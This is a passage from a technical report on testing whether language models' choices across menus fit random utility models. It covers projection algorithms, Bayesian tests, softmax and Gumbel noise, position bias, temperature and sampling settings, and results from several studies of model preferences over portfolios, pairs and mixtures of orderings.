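Listing every ranking and searching for the best weights quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Thirteen options have about 6.2 billion rankings, and storing them takes about 60.7 gigabytes even when the data contain only pairs. Twenty-five options have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings but only about 419 million Block–Marschak polynomials (n × 2^(n−1) for n options), which is within reach of a modern computer. Chang and colleagues prove that the projection problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most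 computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Column generation, the earlier standard method, avoids listing all the rankings. It starts with a few rankings and finds the mixture of them closest to the data. It then searches for the new ranking that would most help reduce the distance, adds it, and repeats until no ranking would help. The search for the next ranking takes most of the time.

Flow-CG, one of the new algorithms, speeds up this search by using the network of menus from Fiorini's proof. Each ranking is a route through the network, so the best ranking to add is the route with the highest total score. The algorithm finds it by working through the network one layer at a time, where a layer holds all the menus of one size. Menus in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many of them at once. With 35 options, one search takes about 7 seconds,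 compared with 2,067 seconds for the older method.

Another new algorithm, BM-ADMM, uses the inequalities directly. In each round, it replaces negative polynomials with zero, moves the shares in each menu towards the observed ones while keeping their total at one, and then looks for a single set of probabilities that agrees with both adjustments. Because the plus and minus signs in the polynomials follow a repeating pattern, the algorithm can use a shortcut similar to the fast Fourier transform without storing the full table of coefficients.

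Flow-CG is faster when the data cover few menus, such as only the pairs, while BM-ADMM is faster once they cover about 1% of all possible menus. With 20 options and that coverage, BM-ADMM took about three seconds or less on problems that the older methods mostly failed to finish in 24 hours. Memory limits how many options each method can handle. On a GPU with 32 gigabytes, the limit is 24 for BM-ADMM and 35 for Flow-CG.

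Both algorithms fill in the unobserved menus to bring the RUM as close as possible to the data, measuring distance only on the observed menus. They would therefore return a distance of zero in the four-option example with the full menu missing. When the flows are the unknowns, as in Turansick's test, each inequality only requires one variable to be non-negative. An existing bootstrap for linear systems requires inequalities of this form.

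Chang and colleagues tried their method, Flow-CG, on pilot data that Mark Dean and colleagues had collected to study choice overload in people. The data covered 25 options (24 ordinary ones and a default) and 301 menus. With 10,000 bootstrap draws, the best existing method took 57 hours and Flow-CG took 25 minutes.

Both methods save some computation by stopping early. The p-value depends only on whether each result is above or below the original distance, so the computer can stop a projection once it has proved which side the result is on. If it can't prove either, it counts the draw as evidence for the RUM, so numerical error can make a rejection harder but not easier.

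The distance for these data was 2.299 and the p-value was 0.139. The observed frequencies were outside the RUM set, but not far enough to reject a RUM at the usual 5% level.

### Evidence in favour of a RUM

A p-value of 0.139 doesn't show that a RUM is right either, because a small or poorly designed experiment would often give a similar result even if no RUM were right. McCausland and colleagues used a Bayesian test that can provide evidence for a RUM. They began with a prior distribution over all possible systems of choice probabilities, including ones that no RUM can produce, and updated it with the data. The Bayes factor for random utility is the posterior probability that all the inequalities hold, divided by the prior probability that they do. If the data raised this probability from 1% to 10%, the Bayes factor would be 10.

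With 40 people per menu, each of the 32 sets of objects provided only slight evidence. Most of it favored random utility, though, and the evidence was much stronger when the sets were combined.

A Bayes factor also shows how demanding a condition is. The probability after seeing the data can't exceed one, so a condition that started with a probability of 80% can't get a Bayes factor above 1.25. McCausland and colleagues ran into this limit with the triangle inequality, which requires that the probability of choosing a over c be no greater than the probability of choosing a over b plus that of choosing b over c. This holds automatically when every pairwise probability is between one third and two thirds, as often happens when researchers pool people with different tastes. They therefore learned very little from the fact that the data satisfied the inequality almost everywhere.

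### How easily the test misses a violation

The model in the earlier example picks a 45% of the time from {a, b} and 50% of the time from the full menu. A test of this inequality alone, at the 5% level, detects the violation about 9% of the time with 20 answers per menu, just under half the time with 500, and about 94% of the time with 2,000, the number Chang and colleagues collected from each language model.

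Simulations of related tests show the same pattern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests random-choice models on subjects who may differ from each other. Its rejection rate was close to 5% on the boundary of the set and rose with sample size and with distance from the set. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences stay the same between single people and couples. When the sample grew from 500 to 1,000, its test could detect violations that involved a smaller proportion of the population.

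The simulations in *Is Complexity the Problem?* also needed fewer observations when repeated decisions were independent than when they were perfectly correlated. This is a good reason to ask a language model each question in a fresh conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them, in which case 2,000 answers would contain no more information than one.

Sampling more answers can't make up for a poor choice of menus. Any choice frequencies on the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} fit some random utility model (RUM), because no option appears in both pairs. Even when pairs overlap, many patterns of choice still pass. For example, a language model that picks a over b, b over c and c over a, each 60% of the time, passes if those three pairs are the only menus.

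Chang and colleagues checked whether using more options made the test on the choice-overload data more demanding. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 12 ordinary options plus the default, keeping only menus of two and three. The median p-value across these subsets was 0.423, compared with 0.143 for all 25 options with the same menu sizes. Neither p-value is low enough to reject a random utility model (RUM), but a researcher who tested only 13 options would usually have found weaker evidence against one.

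### The chooser that always picks the first option

A model with no preferences can pass the test. If it always names the first option listed, and the researcher shuffles the list for every query, it chooses each option in a menu equally often. Uniform choice in every menu fits a RUM, so the model passes, and collecting more answers would not change the result.

Without shuffling, the result depends on the order in which the prompts list the options. If every menu follows the same overall order, the model behaves as if that order were its ranking and passes again. But if the prompts list a before b, b before c, and c before a, the same habit produces a cycle and the model fails. Shuffling prevents this failure but also hides the habit.

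A tendency to pick by list position can hide real violations even when it affects only some answers. Suppose the model in the altered three-option example names the first-listed option in 24% of its answers and otherwise chooses as before. With shuffled lists, a's share becomes 46.2% in {a, b} and 46.0% in the full menu. The violation disappears and the choice shares now fit a RUM, although 76% of the answers still come from a process that doesn't.

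The remedy is to record each option's position in the list and count how often the model chooses each position. If the model always chose the first option listed, all of its choices would fall in the first position, whereas a model that responds only to the options themselves would choose each position about equally often.

### When the distance matters more than the p-value

With some language models, researchers can read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling. For a menu of four options, they can average these probabilities over all 24 orders to get the exact choice probabilities for a shuffled list. These have no sampling error, so no bootstrap is needed, and any violation rules out an exact fit to a RUM, however small it is. If adding an option to the menu raises another option's share from 0.500 to 0.501, that is as much a violation as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

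With very large samples, it is also more useful to estimate how large the distance is than to report only whether the test rejects. With about 1.4 million answers per menu, a test of that single inequality would reject half the time because of a rise of 0.001, which would change few people's view of a model.

The distance adds up departures over all the menus, so comparing two models' distances makes sense only if they faced the same menus. The small violation in the three-option example gives a distance of 0.046. If a model had the same violation in 100 separate sets of three options, the combined distance would be 0.46.

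Sampling noise also makes the estimated distance too large on average. For a chooser on the boundary, for example, errors in one direction increase the distance, and errors in the other can't take it below zero. Chang and colleagues therefore also report an interval. The distance can't change by more than the frequencies move, so they set the margin on each side to the 95th percentile of that movement in the bootstrap. The interval is wider than necessary, but it remains valid near the boundary, where ordinary two-sided intervals from the numerical delta method may not be.

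Chang and colleagues treat the distance as a measure of departure from "stochastic rationality". Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, reject this use for a single chooser because it assumes that every RUM is fully rational. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. The politician fits a RUM perfectly, so the distance is zero, but most people would call this behaviour inconsistent.

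Their own measure turns choice frequencies into yes-or-no choices. It counts an option as chosen if its frequency is at least some fraction of the highest frequency in the menu, then checks whether one preference relation could explain the results. They repeat this for every possible fraction. The resulting ordering places some RUMs at the very bottom and uniform choice at the top, because uniform choice looks like indifference between all the options. A chooser that always picks the first option would therefore also get the best possible score, as long as the researcher shuffled the list.

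## Does softmax sampling already make a language model a random utility maximiser?

Softmax sampling doesn't guarantee that a language model's choices across menus come from a stable random utility. The softmax is a random utility model, but it covers only one prompt at a time. Each new menu needs a new prompt, which may change the utilities, so the model's choices can still fail the test.

### Scores plus noise

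After reading a prompt, the model computes a logit score for every token in its vocabulary. If u(i) is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the model outputs token i with probability

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / (the sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over every token j).

Suppose only the tokens A, B and C have any real chance of being sampled, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model outputs A 67% of the time at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2.

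We can get the same probabilities by adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total. Draw a separate ε(i) for each token from the standard Gumbel distribution (another name for the type I extreme value distribution), where the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Then output the token with the largest u(i) + τε(i). To see why this works, write w(i) for exp(u(i)/τ):

1. Hold the noise on token i fixed and let t = exp(−ε(i)). Token j loses to i if ε(j) is less than ε(i) + (u(i) − u(j))/τ. By the Gumbel formula, this has probability exp(−t × w(j)/w(i)).
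2. The draws are independent, so we multiply these probabilities over all the other tokens. If S is the sum of their w(j), token i beats them all with probability exp(−t × S/w(i)).
3. Across draws of ε(i), t has density exp(−t) on the positive numbers. Averaging over t gives 1/(1 + S/w(i)), or w(i)/(w(i) + S), which is the softmax formula.

Programmers call this the Gumbel-max trick. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves that the trick works and uses it to sample text. The trick also separates the random draw from everything the model computes, which is why *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adopts it.

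### Why the identity doesn't settle the question

The proof assumes the scores are fixed. A logit model over options must use the same scores for every menu, but a language model computes new ones whenever the prompt changes.

A softmax can produce any set of positive choice probabilities if the scores are free to change with the menu, because we can set the score of x after menu A to the logarithm of p(x, A). In the altered three-option example, a gets 45% of the choices from {a, b} and 50% from the full menu. Scores of log 0.45 and log 0.55 after the first prompt, and log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2 after the second, reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. Every answer then maximises a score plus Gumbel noise, but no single RUM fits both menus.

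The identity between softmax and logit would be enough to make the model a random utility maximiser if researchers could change the menu without changing the prompt. For example, they could list every option each time and prevent the model from sampling the labels of unavailable ones. The scores would stay the same, so the choices would follow a logit whatever the model had learned, and the experiment would test the sampler rather than the model's preferences.

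### A test with investment portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove the identity and then check whether the scores stay consistent across prompts. They test twelve models that answer without reasoning first. A typical question offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model completes it with a letter.

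The study read the scores directly for the seven open-weight models and mostly sampled 20 to 50 answers per menu for the five commercial ones. The temperature was always 1.

They also asked each question with the portfolios swapped between labels A and B. Suppose label A's score exceeds label B's by 1.5 originally and by 0.5 after the swap. Half the difference between these two margins, 0.5, is the model's preference for the portfolio first labelled A. Half their sum, 1.0, is a bonus for label A or its position.

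Buchanan and Foster turned the answers into six indices, each running from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the offered labels.
- Reflexivity uses menus with the same portfolio under both labels. It is 1 if the labels are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
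- Transitivity takes chains in which the model favours a over b and b over c, and counts how often it also favours a over c.
- Continuity gradually changes a portfolio that the model ranks below a reference portfolio into one that it ranks above, and checks for a point of indifference on the way.
- The IIA index adds a third portfolio that is worse than both others on return and risk. If the log odds between the original two change by D, the index is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)).

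All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other results. Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula to each model's choices, and the last column gives the formula's scale, which is how much the model's score gap grows for each extra unit of utility.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
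| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
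| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

Most models gave nearly all their answers to one label when the portfolios were identical. Even the best reflexivity score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. The bias mattered less when the portfolios differed. The open-weight models never picked the same position in both layouts when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility.

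Transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1.000, so the models' majority preferences rarely formed cycles. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, but with only 25 answers per pair, chance may have reversed some of its close majorities. Even real cycles don't rule out a RUM, as the earlier example with 60% majorities showed.

The IIA index ranged from 0.122, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, to 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.17. Even a factor of 15 can be a small change in probability, such as from 99.9% to 98.5%. This fits the finding that the third portfolio changed the strength of the models' preferences more than their order.

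Buchanan and Foster say that IIA scores vary strongly with reflexivity, which suggests that position bias affects both. However, the correlation across the twelve models in their table is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 has one of the lowest IIA scores despite high reflexivity, and Gemini has a high IIA score despite a reflexivity of zero.

The scale of a model's utilities explains more about its IIA score. If an extra option shrinks every utility gap by a tenth, a gap of 1 shrinks by 0.1 and gives an IIA score of 0.95, while a gap of 10 shrinks by 1 and gives 0.54. In 20 of the 21 pairs that the seven open-weight models form, the model with the larger scale has the lower IIA score.

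Evidence from fine-tuning (further training towards a set goal) supports this. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen attitude to risk, its scale rose from 0.039 to 0.733 and its IIA score fell from 0.920 to 0.355. Training that also penalised changes in the odds gave a score of 0.948 at a scale of 1.0. So a low score does reflect unstable odds, but the difference between two models' scores isn't a fair measure of how much less stable one model's utilities are.

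### What a failure of IIA rejects

IIA follows from the logit but not from random utility in general, so the IIA scores are evidence against a logit with fixed scores but not against the general RUM.

Comparing choices from a pair of options with choices from the same pair plus a third can rule out every RUM only if one of the original options gains probability when the third is added. Buchanan and Foster report the change in the odds, but not the three-option choice shares that would show this directly.

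Their other results make such gains likely for some models. When one portfolio was better on both counts, the open-weight models' score gaps averaged 6.1, which leaves the worse portfolio about 0.2% of the choices. If a third portfolio takes so little, almost any change in the odds between the other two has to raise one of their shares. Suppose two portfolios split 50/50 and the odds move to 1.5 to 1, which gives an IIA score of 0.8. One share then rises to about 60%, so no RUM fits.

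This reasoning doesn't work for Llama 3.1 (8B), whose scale is so small that, with a utility gap of 10, it still chooses the worse portfolio in a pair about 40% of the time. The third portfolio could take a large share from both of the others, so the odds between them could shift by 17% without either gaining share. We could settle this for all seven open-weight models without new queries by using the recorded scores to average the three-option probabilities over the possible orders, then comparing those averages with the shares in the pair.

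### Labels, refusals and sampling settings

A test of choices between options also needs a rule for which tokens count as choosing each option. "A" with and without a leading space are usually different tokens, so Buchanan and Foster sum the probabilities of all tokens that read as the same letter. Llama 3.1 has seven such tokens for A and eight for B. The totals still follow a softmax, because a group of tokens behaves like a single token with score τ × log(the sum of exp(u(i)/τ) over the group).

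Some probability goes to tokens that name no option, about a quarter of it for Llama 3.1 (70B). Some of these tokens can be harmless formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter, but others may begin a refusal or a request for more information.

Dropping these answers can hide a violation. Suppose a model splits 50/50 between a and b and never refuses, but when c is added, it picks a and b 30% of the time each, picks c 20% of the time, and refuses the other 20%. If we drop the refusals, the shares of a and b each fall from 50% to 37.5%, and a RUM fits. But if we treat refusing as an option that is always available, adding c raises its share from 0% to 20%, which no RUM allows. Choice overload in people can produce the same pattern, with a default option in place of the refusal.

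Chang and colleagues tried to prevent the problem through the prompt, where they told the model that it was spending its own money, ruled out ties, refusals and "None of them", and asked for a number only. This produces cleaner data, but the test can't detect a model that would rather refuse when the menu gets longer. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, recorded unreadable answers as missing instead of assigning them to a default option, and found very few of them.

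Temperature can decide whether a model passes. If we keep the scores from the altered three-option example and change only the temperature, a's share becomes:

| Temperature | From {a, b} | From {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 41.5% |

At temperature 0.5, the violation is about five times as large as at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it disappears and a RUM fits all the menus. The distance to the RUM set therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and comparing two models at different temperatures would be misleading.

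At temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest score. If the order of the options is fixed too, every choice probability is 0 or 1, and the choices fit a RUM only if they fit a single ranking.

Researchers still fit logits to choices made at temperature 0, but the noise then represents unexplained differences between questions, not variation in answers to the same question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between hotel rooms in 240 different pairs at temperature 0. The noise in its logit stands for differences between pairs that the listed features don't explain. Ten runs at temperature 0.7 gave similar average values for the room features, though the estimates for Llama 3.3 70B varied widely between runs.

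Another common setting, top-p, discards all but the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p, then samples from that set. This can break a RUM even if the scores never change. Suppose p is 0.9 and the softmax gives a 92% and b 8%. The sampler keeps only a, so b is never chosen. If a third option, c, changes the softmax probabilities to 87% for a, 7.5% for b and 5.7% for c, the sampler must also keep b to get past 90%. Adding c therefore raises b's share from zero to 8%. Buchanan and Foster avoided this by setting top-p to 1, which keeps every token.

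Testers can't always control these settings. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because it doesn't support temperature 0. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, temperature and top-p have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Repeated answers from such a model still give valid choice frequencies, but only for the provider's settings.

### When the model reasons first

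Temperature has a less direct effect when a model writes something before it chooses. Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess insurance claims or gambles in writing and then choose from menus of two to four options. He estimated how sensitive the choices were to expected utility at five temperatures. If the model's scores for the options were a fixed multiple of expected utility, halving the temperature would double this sensitivity. He detected an effect of temperature in only two of the four combinations of model and task. Temperature also applied to the written assessments, so it could change what the model was choosing between as well as the final draw.

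With a reasoning model, most of the randomness may come from the reasoning. One run may settle on price as the deciding factor and another on battery life, after which the answer is almost certain. We can treat the conclusion of the reasoning as a random state:

p(x, A) = the sum, over all states, of (the probability of the state given A) × (the probability of choosing x from A in that state).

This is a RUM if each state implies one ranking of all the options and the probabilities of the states don't depend on the menu. If either condition fails, a RUM may not fit.

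The probability of settling on each factor could easily depend on the menu, because the model reads the options before it starts to reason. Suppose it chooses between a cheap watch and one with a long battery life, and settles on price half the time and battery life the other half. Adding a very expensive watch with a poor battery might make it settle on price 70% of the time. The cheap watch's share would then rise from 50% to 70%, which no RUM allows, even though each factor still implies one ranking.

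A state may also fail to imply a ranking. A model that decides to buy the middle-priced watch will pick the $200 one from a menu of $100, $200 and $300, but the $300 one from a menu of $200, $300 and $400. The first choice requires the $200 watch to rank above the $300 one and the second requires the reverse, so no single ranking can produce both.

We could instead treat the Gumbel noise behind all the reasoning tokens as the state. Its distribution is the same for every menu, but the same noise can lead to different reasoning after a different prompt, so a given draw of the noise may not imply one ranking. Researchers could check this with an open-weight model by reusing the same noise for every menu. If the choices under each draw fit one ranking, the overall choice frequencies would fit a RUM. The frequencies might still fit a RUM even if some draws failed this test, because a RUM only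 has to match the overall frequencies.

Buchanan and Foster asked four of the smaller open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The scale rose in all four, so their choices became more predictable. Position bias also grew, even relative to the larger scale, and in Qwen 3 (8B) the bias switched from the first option to the second. Buchanan and Foster report no IIA scores for these runs, so we don't know whether reasoning made the odds between two portfolios more stable when a third was added.

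## Can pairwise comparisons alone answer the question?

Most studies of language models' preferences offer only two options at a time. Covering every pair takes far fewer questions than covering every menu, since 50 items make 1,225 pairs but more than a quadrillion menus. Pairwise choices can show that no RUM fits, and can rule out the narrower models even more easily, but they can't confirm that a RUM fits a language model's choices in general, because they leave every larger menu untested.

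### What a RUM requires of pairs

Write p(a, b) for the probability of picking a over b. In a RUM, this is the total probability of the rankings that put a above b. A single ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences a over b, b over c, and c over a, because all three would form a cycle. Averaging over the rankings gives

p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality rewritten as a limit on cycles. It must hold for every three options, in both directions around the cycle. With up to five options, any pairwise probabilities that satisfy these inequalities fit some RUM.

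With six options, satisfying the triangle inequality no longer guarantees that a random utility model (RUM) fits. Take options a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3. Suppose each b always beats the two a's with a different number, and every other pair splits 50/50. No three options break the triangle inequality. But a ranking consistent with these choices can't put both a1 above b1 and a2 above b2, because b1 always beats a2 and b2 always beats a1, so the ranking would contain a cycle. The same goes for any two of the three matching pairs. So the probabilities that a1 beats b1, a2 beats b2 and a3 beats b3 can add up to at most one under a RUM. Here they add up to 1.5, so no RUM fits.

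The number of extra conditions grows very quickly with the number of options. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, 2017) knew of no complete list for more than seven options, and the list for eight has at least 488,602,996 inequalities. Researchers therefore test larger sets by searching directly for a distribution over rankings, or by using network flows. The triangle inequalities are still a useful quick check, because a violation of any one of them rules out every RUM.

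### Majority cycles can fit a RUM

Suppose a chooser draws each of the rankings abc, bca and cab a third of the time. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. The chooser therefore picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 2/3. These three probabilities sum to 2, the most that a RUM allows.

McCausland and colleagues point out that this is essentially the voting paradox Condorcet published in 1785, in which every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority's preferences go in a circle. Ok and Tserenjigmid found a similar pattern within individuals. They reanalysed repeated choices by 26 people and found four whose majority choices were intransitive but still consistent with a RUM.

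Cycles like this break stochastic transitivity, which extends ordinary transitivity to probabilities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* distinguishes three versions. Each starts from a chooser who picks a over b and b over c at least half the time, and sets a minimum for p(a, c):

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller of p(a, b) and p(b, c).
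- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of the two.

In Condorcet's case p(a, c) is only 1/3, so even the weak version fails.

Every independent-noise model satisfies the strong version, because p(x, y) depends only on the gap, x's score minus y's, and never falls as the gap grows. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, neither of those two gaps is negative. The gap between a and c is their sum, so it is at least as large as either one, and p(a, c) is at least as large as both p(a, b) and p(b, c).

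A RUM can break strong transitivity without any cycle. Suppose the black watch now costs a dollar less than the grey one. Half the time the shopping assistant ranks the watches black, grey, rival, and the other half rival, black, grey. It always picks black over grey because the two are nearly identical and black is cheaper. The dollar makes no difference to its choice between brands, so it picks either watch over the rival only half the time. Strong transitivity would require it to pick black over the rival every time.

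### One score for each outcome

The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

p(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

The outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the model can't produce a majority cycle. But it can break strong transitivity. For example, it nearly reproduces the new watch shares when black's mean is slightly above grey's and only the rival has much noise.

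| Model | Majority cycles | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Impossible | Always holds | Always holds |
| Thurstone with unequal variances | Impossible | Can fail | Always holds |
| General RUM | Possible | Can fail | Always holds |

Mazeika and colleagues measured how accurately their fitted utilities predicted which of two outcomes the language model would choose more often. They converted the probabilities into yes-or-no preferences before scoring the predictions, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* used the same measure. The conversion discards the strength of each preference, which is most of what a test of random utility needs. Suppose a model picks a over b 95% of the time, b over c 95% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time. The order a, b, c predicts every majority correctly, and there is no cycle. But 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40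 = 2.30, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no random utility model fits. High accuracy and a low rate of cycles are therefore not enough to show that the choices come from a stable random utility.

Assuming one utility distribution per outcome also affects how we read the results. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If the model's answers reflect different orderings on different occasions, that rate is an average that perhaps none of the orderings would imply.

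### Testing for a single ordering

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one set of scores plus noise explains a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

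The test measures departures from strong transitivity. It first orders the items by average win rate against the others. For any three items a, b and c in that order, the deficit is the amount by which p(a, c) falls short of the larger of p(a, b) and p(b, c), or zero if there is no shortfall. The test statistic is the mean deficit over all 19,600 sets of three.

Sampling error produces some deficit even when strong transitivity holds. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which the probability of winning never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and compared their deficits with the observed one. The curve can otherwise take any shape, so the test doesn't assume a logit or Gaussian noise.

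The real deficits were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. Its median across these conditions was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

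An excess as small as 0.0002 means little, because it could come from approximation error in the simulated data, which use average win rates in place of the unknown scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this substitution for scores that lie close together. An excess of 0.092 is much harder to attribute to approximation error.

Position bias is a more serious alternative, because analysing each order separately doesn't remove it. Suppose a model follows a logit, with b scoring 2 points more than a, and c scoring 2 more than b. The model also adds 3 points to whichever option comes first, and the prompts always list the options in alphabetical order. It then picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 73% of the time. This breaks strong transitivity and even the triangle inequality, although the scores never change. Averaging the two orders removes the cycle. The pooled analysis averaged them,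 but it also mixed the four wordings, and the options' scores could differ between wordings.

The random letters may not remove label bias either. In the published procedure, the computer draws two letters for each pair of items and uses them in all of that pair's questions. If a model favours some letters, the bias shifts the frequencies for that pair and doesn't average out. Chawla and colleagues mention a check for this but didn't run it. A cleaner test would fix the wording, average the two orders and draw new letters for every question.

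### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model contains several coherent orderings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". They model this as a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores for all 50 items. For each answer, the mixture draws one component according to fixed weights. The answer is then a fair coin toss with some probability, and otherwise follows that component's scores.

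The table below shows the effective number of components. It is 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. Human answers to the moral dilemmas had three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, giving an effective number of 2.57. A dagger marks a fit that didn't converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
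| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The figure of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so DeepSeek-R1 14B might need more components than the mixture allows. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

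Some components look like moral outlooks. The largest human component gives priority to children and pregnant women, while the second gives priority to doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. On factual questions, differences between components are more likely to reflect confusion. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components and 41st in the dominant one.

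To check whether the extra components were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They didn't compare the mixture with Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model, whose unequal variances can also break strong transitivity.

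### How one component can fail the test

Eight combinations of model and task have an effective count of 1.00, but all of those with published deficits fail the transitivity test. Gemma 4 31B has a median excess of 0.033 on the moral dilemmas, and OLMo 3 7B has 0.077 on half-lives. These results seem contradictory if a count of one means that a single ordering explains the choices.

The count shows that more orderings wouldn't improve the fit enough to justify their extra scores. Each one adds 49 free scores, and the method starts with a preference for few orderings. A second ordering helps when many pairs depart from the first in a coordinated way, but much less when the departures are specific to individual pairs, as they would be if the letters used as labels caused them.

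The mixture also can't reproduce some cycles, however many components it has. If a model picked a over b, b over c, and c over a 90% of the time each, the three probabilities would sum to 2.7. In any mixture of Bradley–Terry models, they can sum to no more than 2, or about 67% each. Chawla and colleagues didn't test this limit, called the triangle inequality, so we don't know how often choices exceeded it.

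### Did the study reject random utility?

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility models" to mean models with one score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise. This report calls them independent-noise models. These are the models that the transitivity test rejects.

The mixture they propose instead is a RUM in Block and Marschak's sense. Each Bradley–Terry component corresponds to a distribution over rankings, and a fair coin toss gives the same pairwise choice probabilities as drawing a ranking uniformly at random. Mixing these distributions with fixed weights gives another distribution over rankings. So the mixture's better predictions support a wider RUM over a narrower one and don't count against stable random utility in general.

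The rejection doesn't rule out the model of Mazeika and colleagues either. Chawla and colleagues cite that model as their most direct target and describe Thurstone models as satisfying strong transitivity, but Thurstone models are guaranteed to do so only when every outcome has the same variance.

They also acknowledge that they can't separate multiple orderings from noise that is correlated across items, because both are distributions over rankings. For example, the two colours of watch could move up and down the ranking together because the assistant switches between two outlooks, or because one random influence affects both colours.

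### Testing the general RUM on pairs

Two studies tested the general RUM directly and got quite different results. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) asked 20 open-weight models to choose between gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. Each set had five gambles, so the triangle inequalities were a complete test. Song and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly and averaged them over the two orders of each pair.

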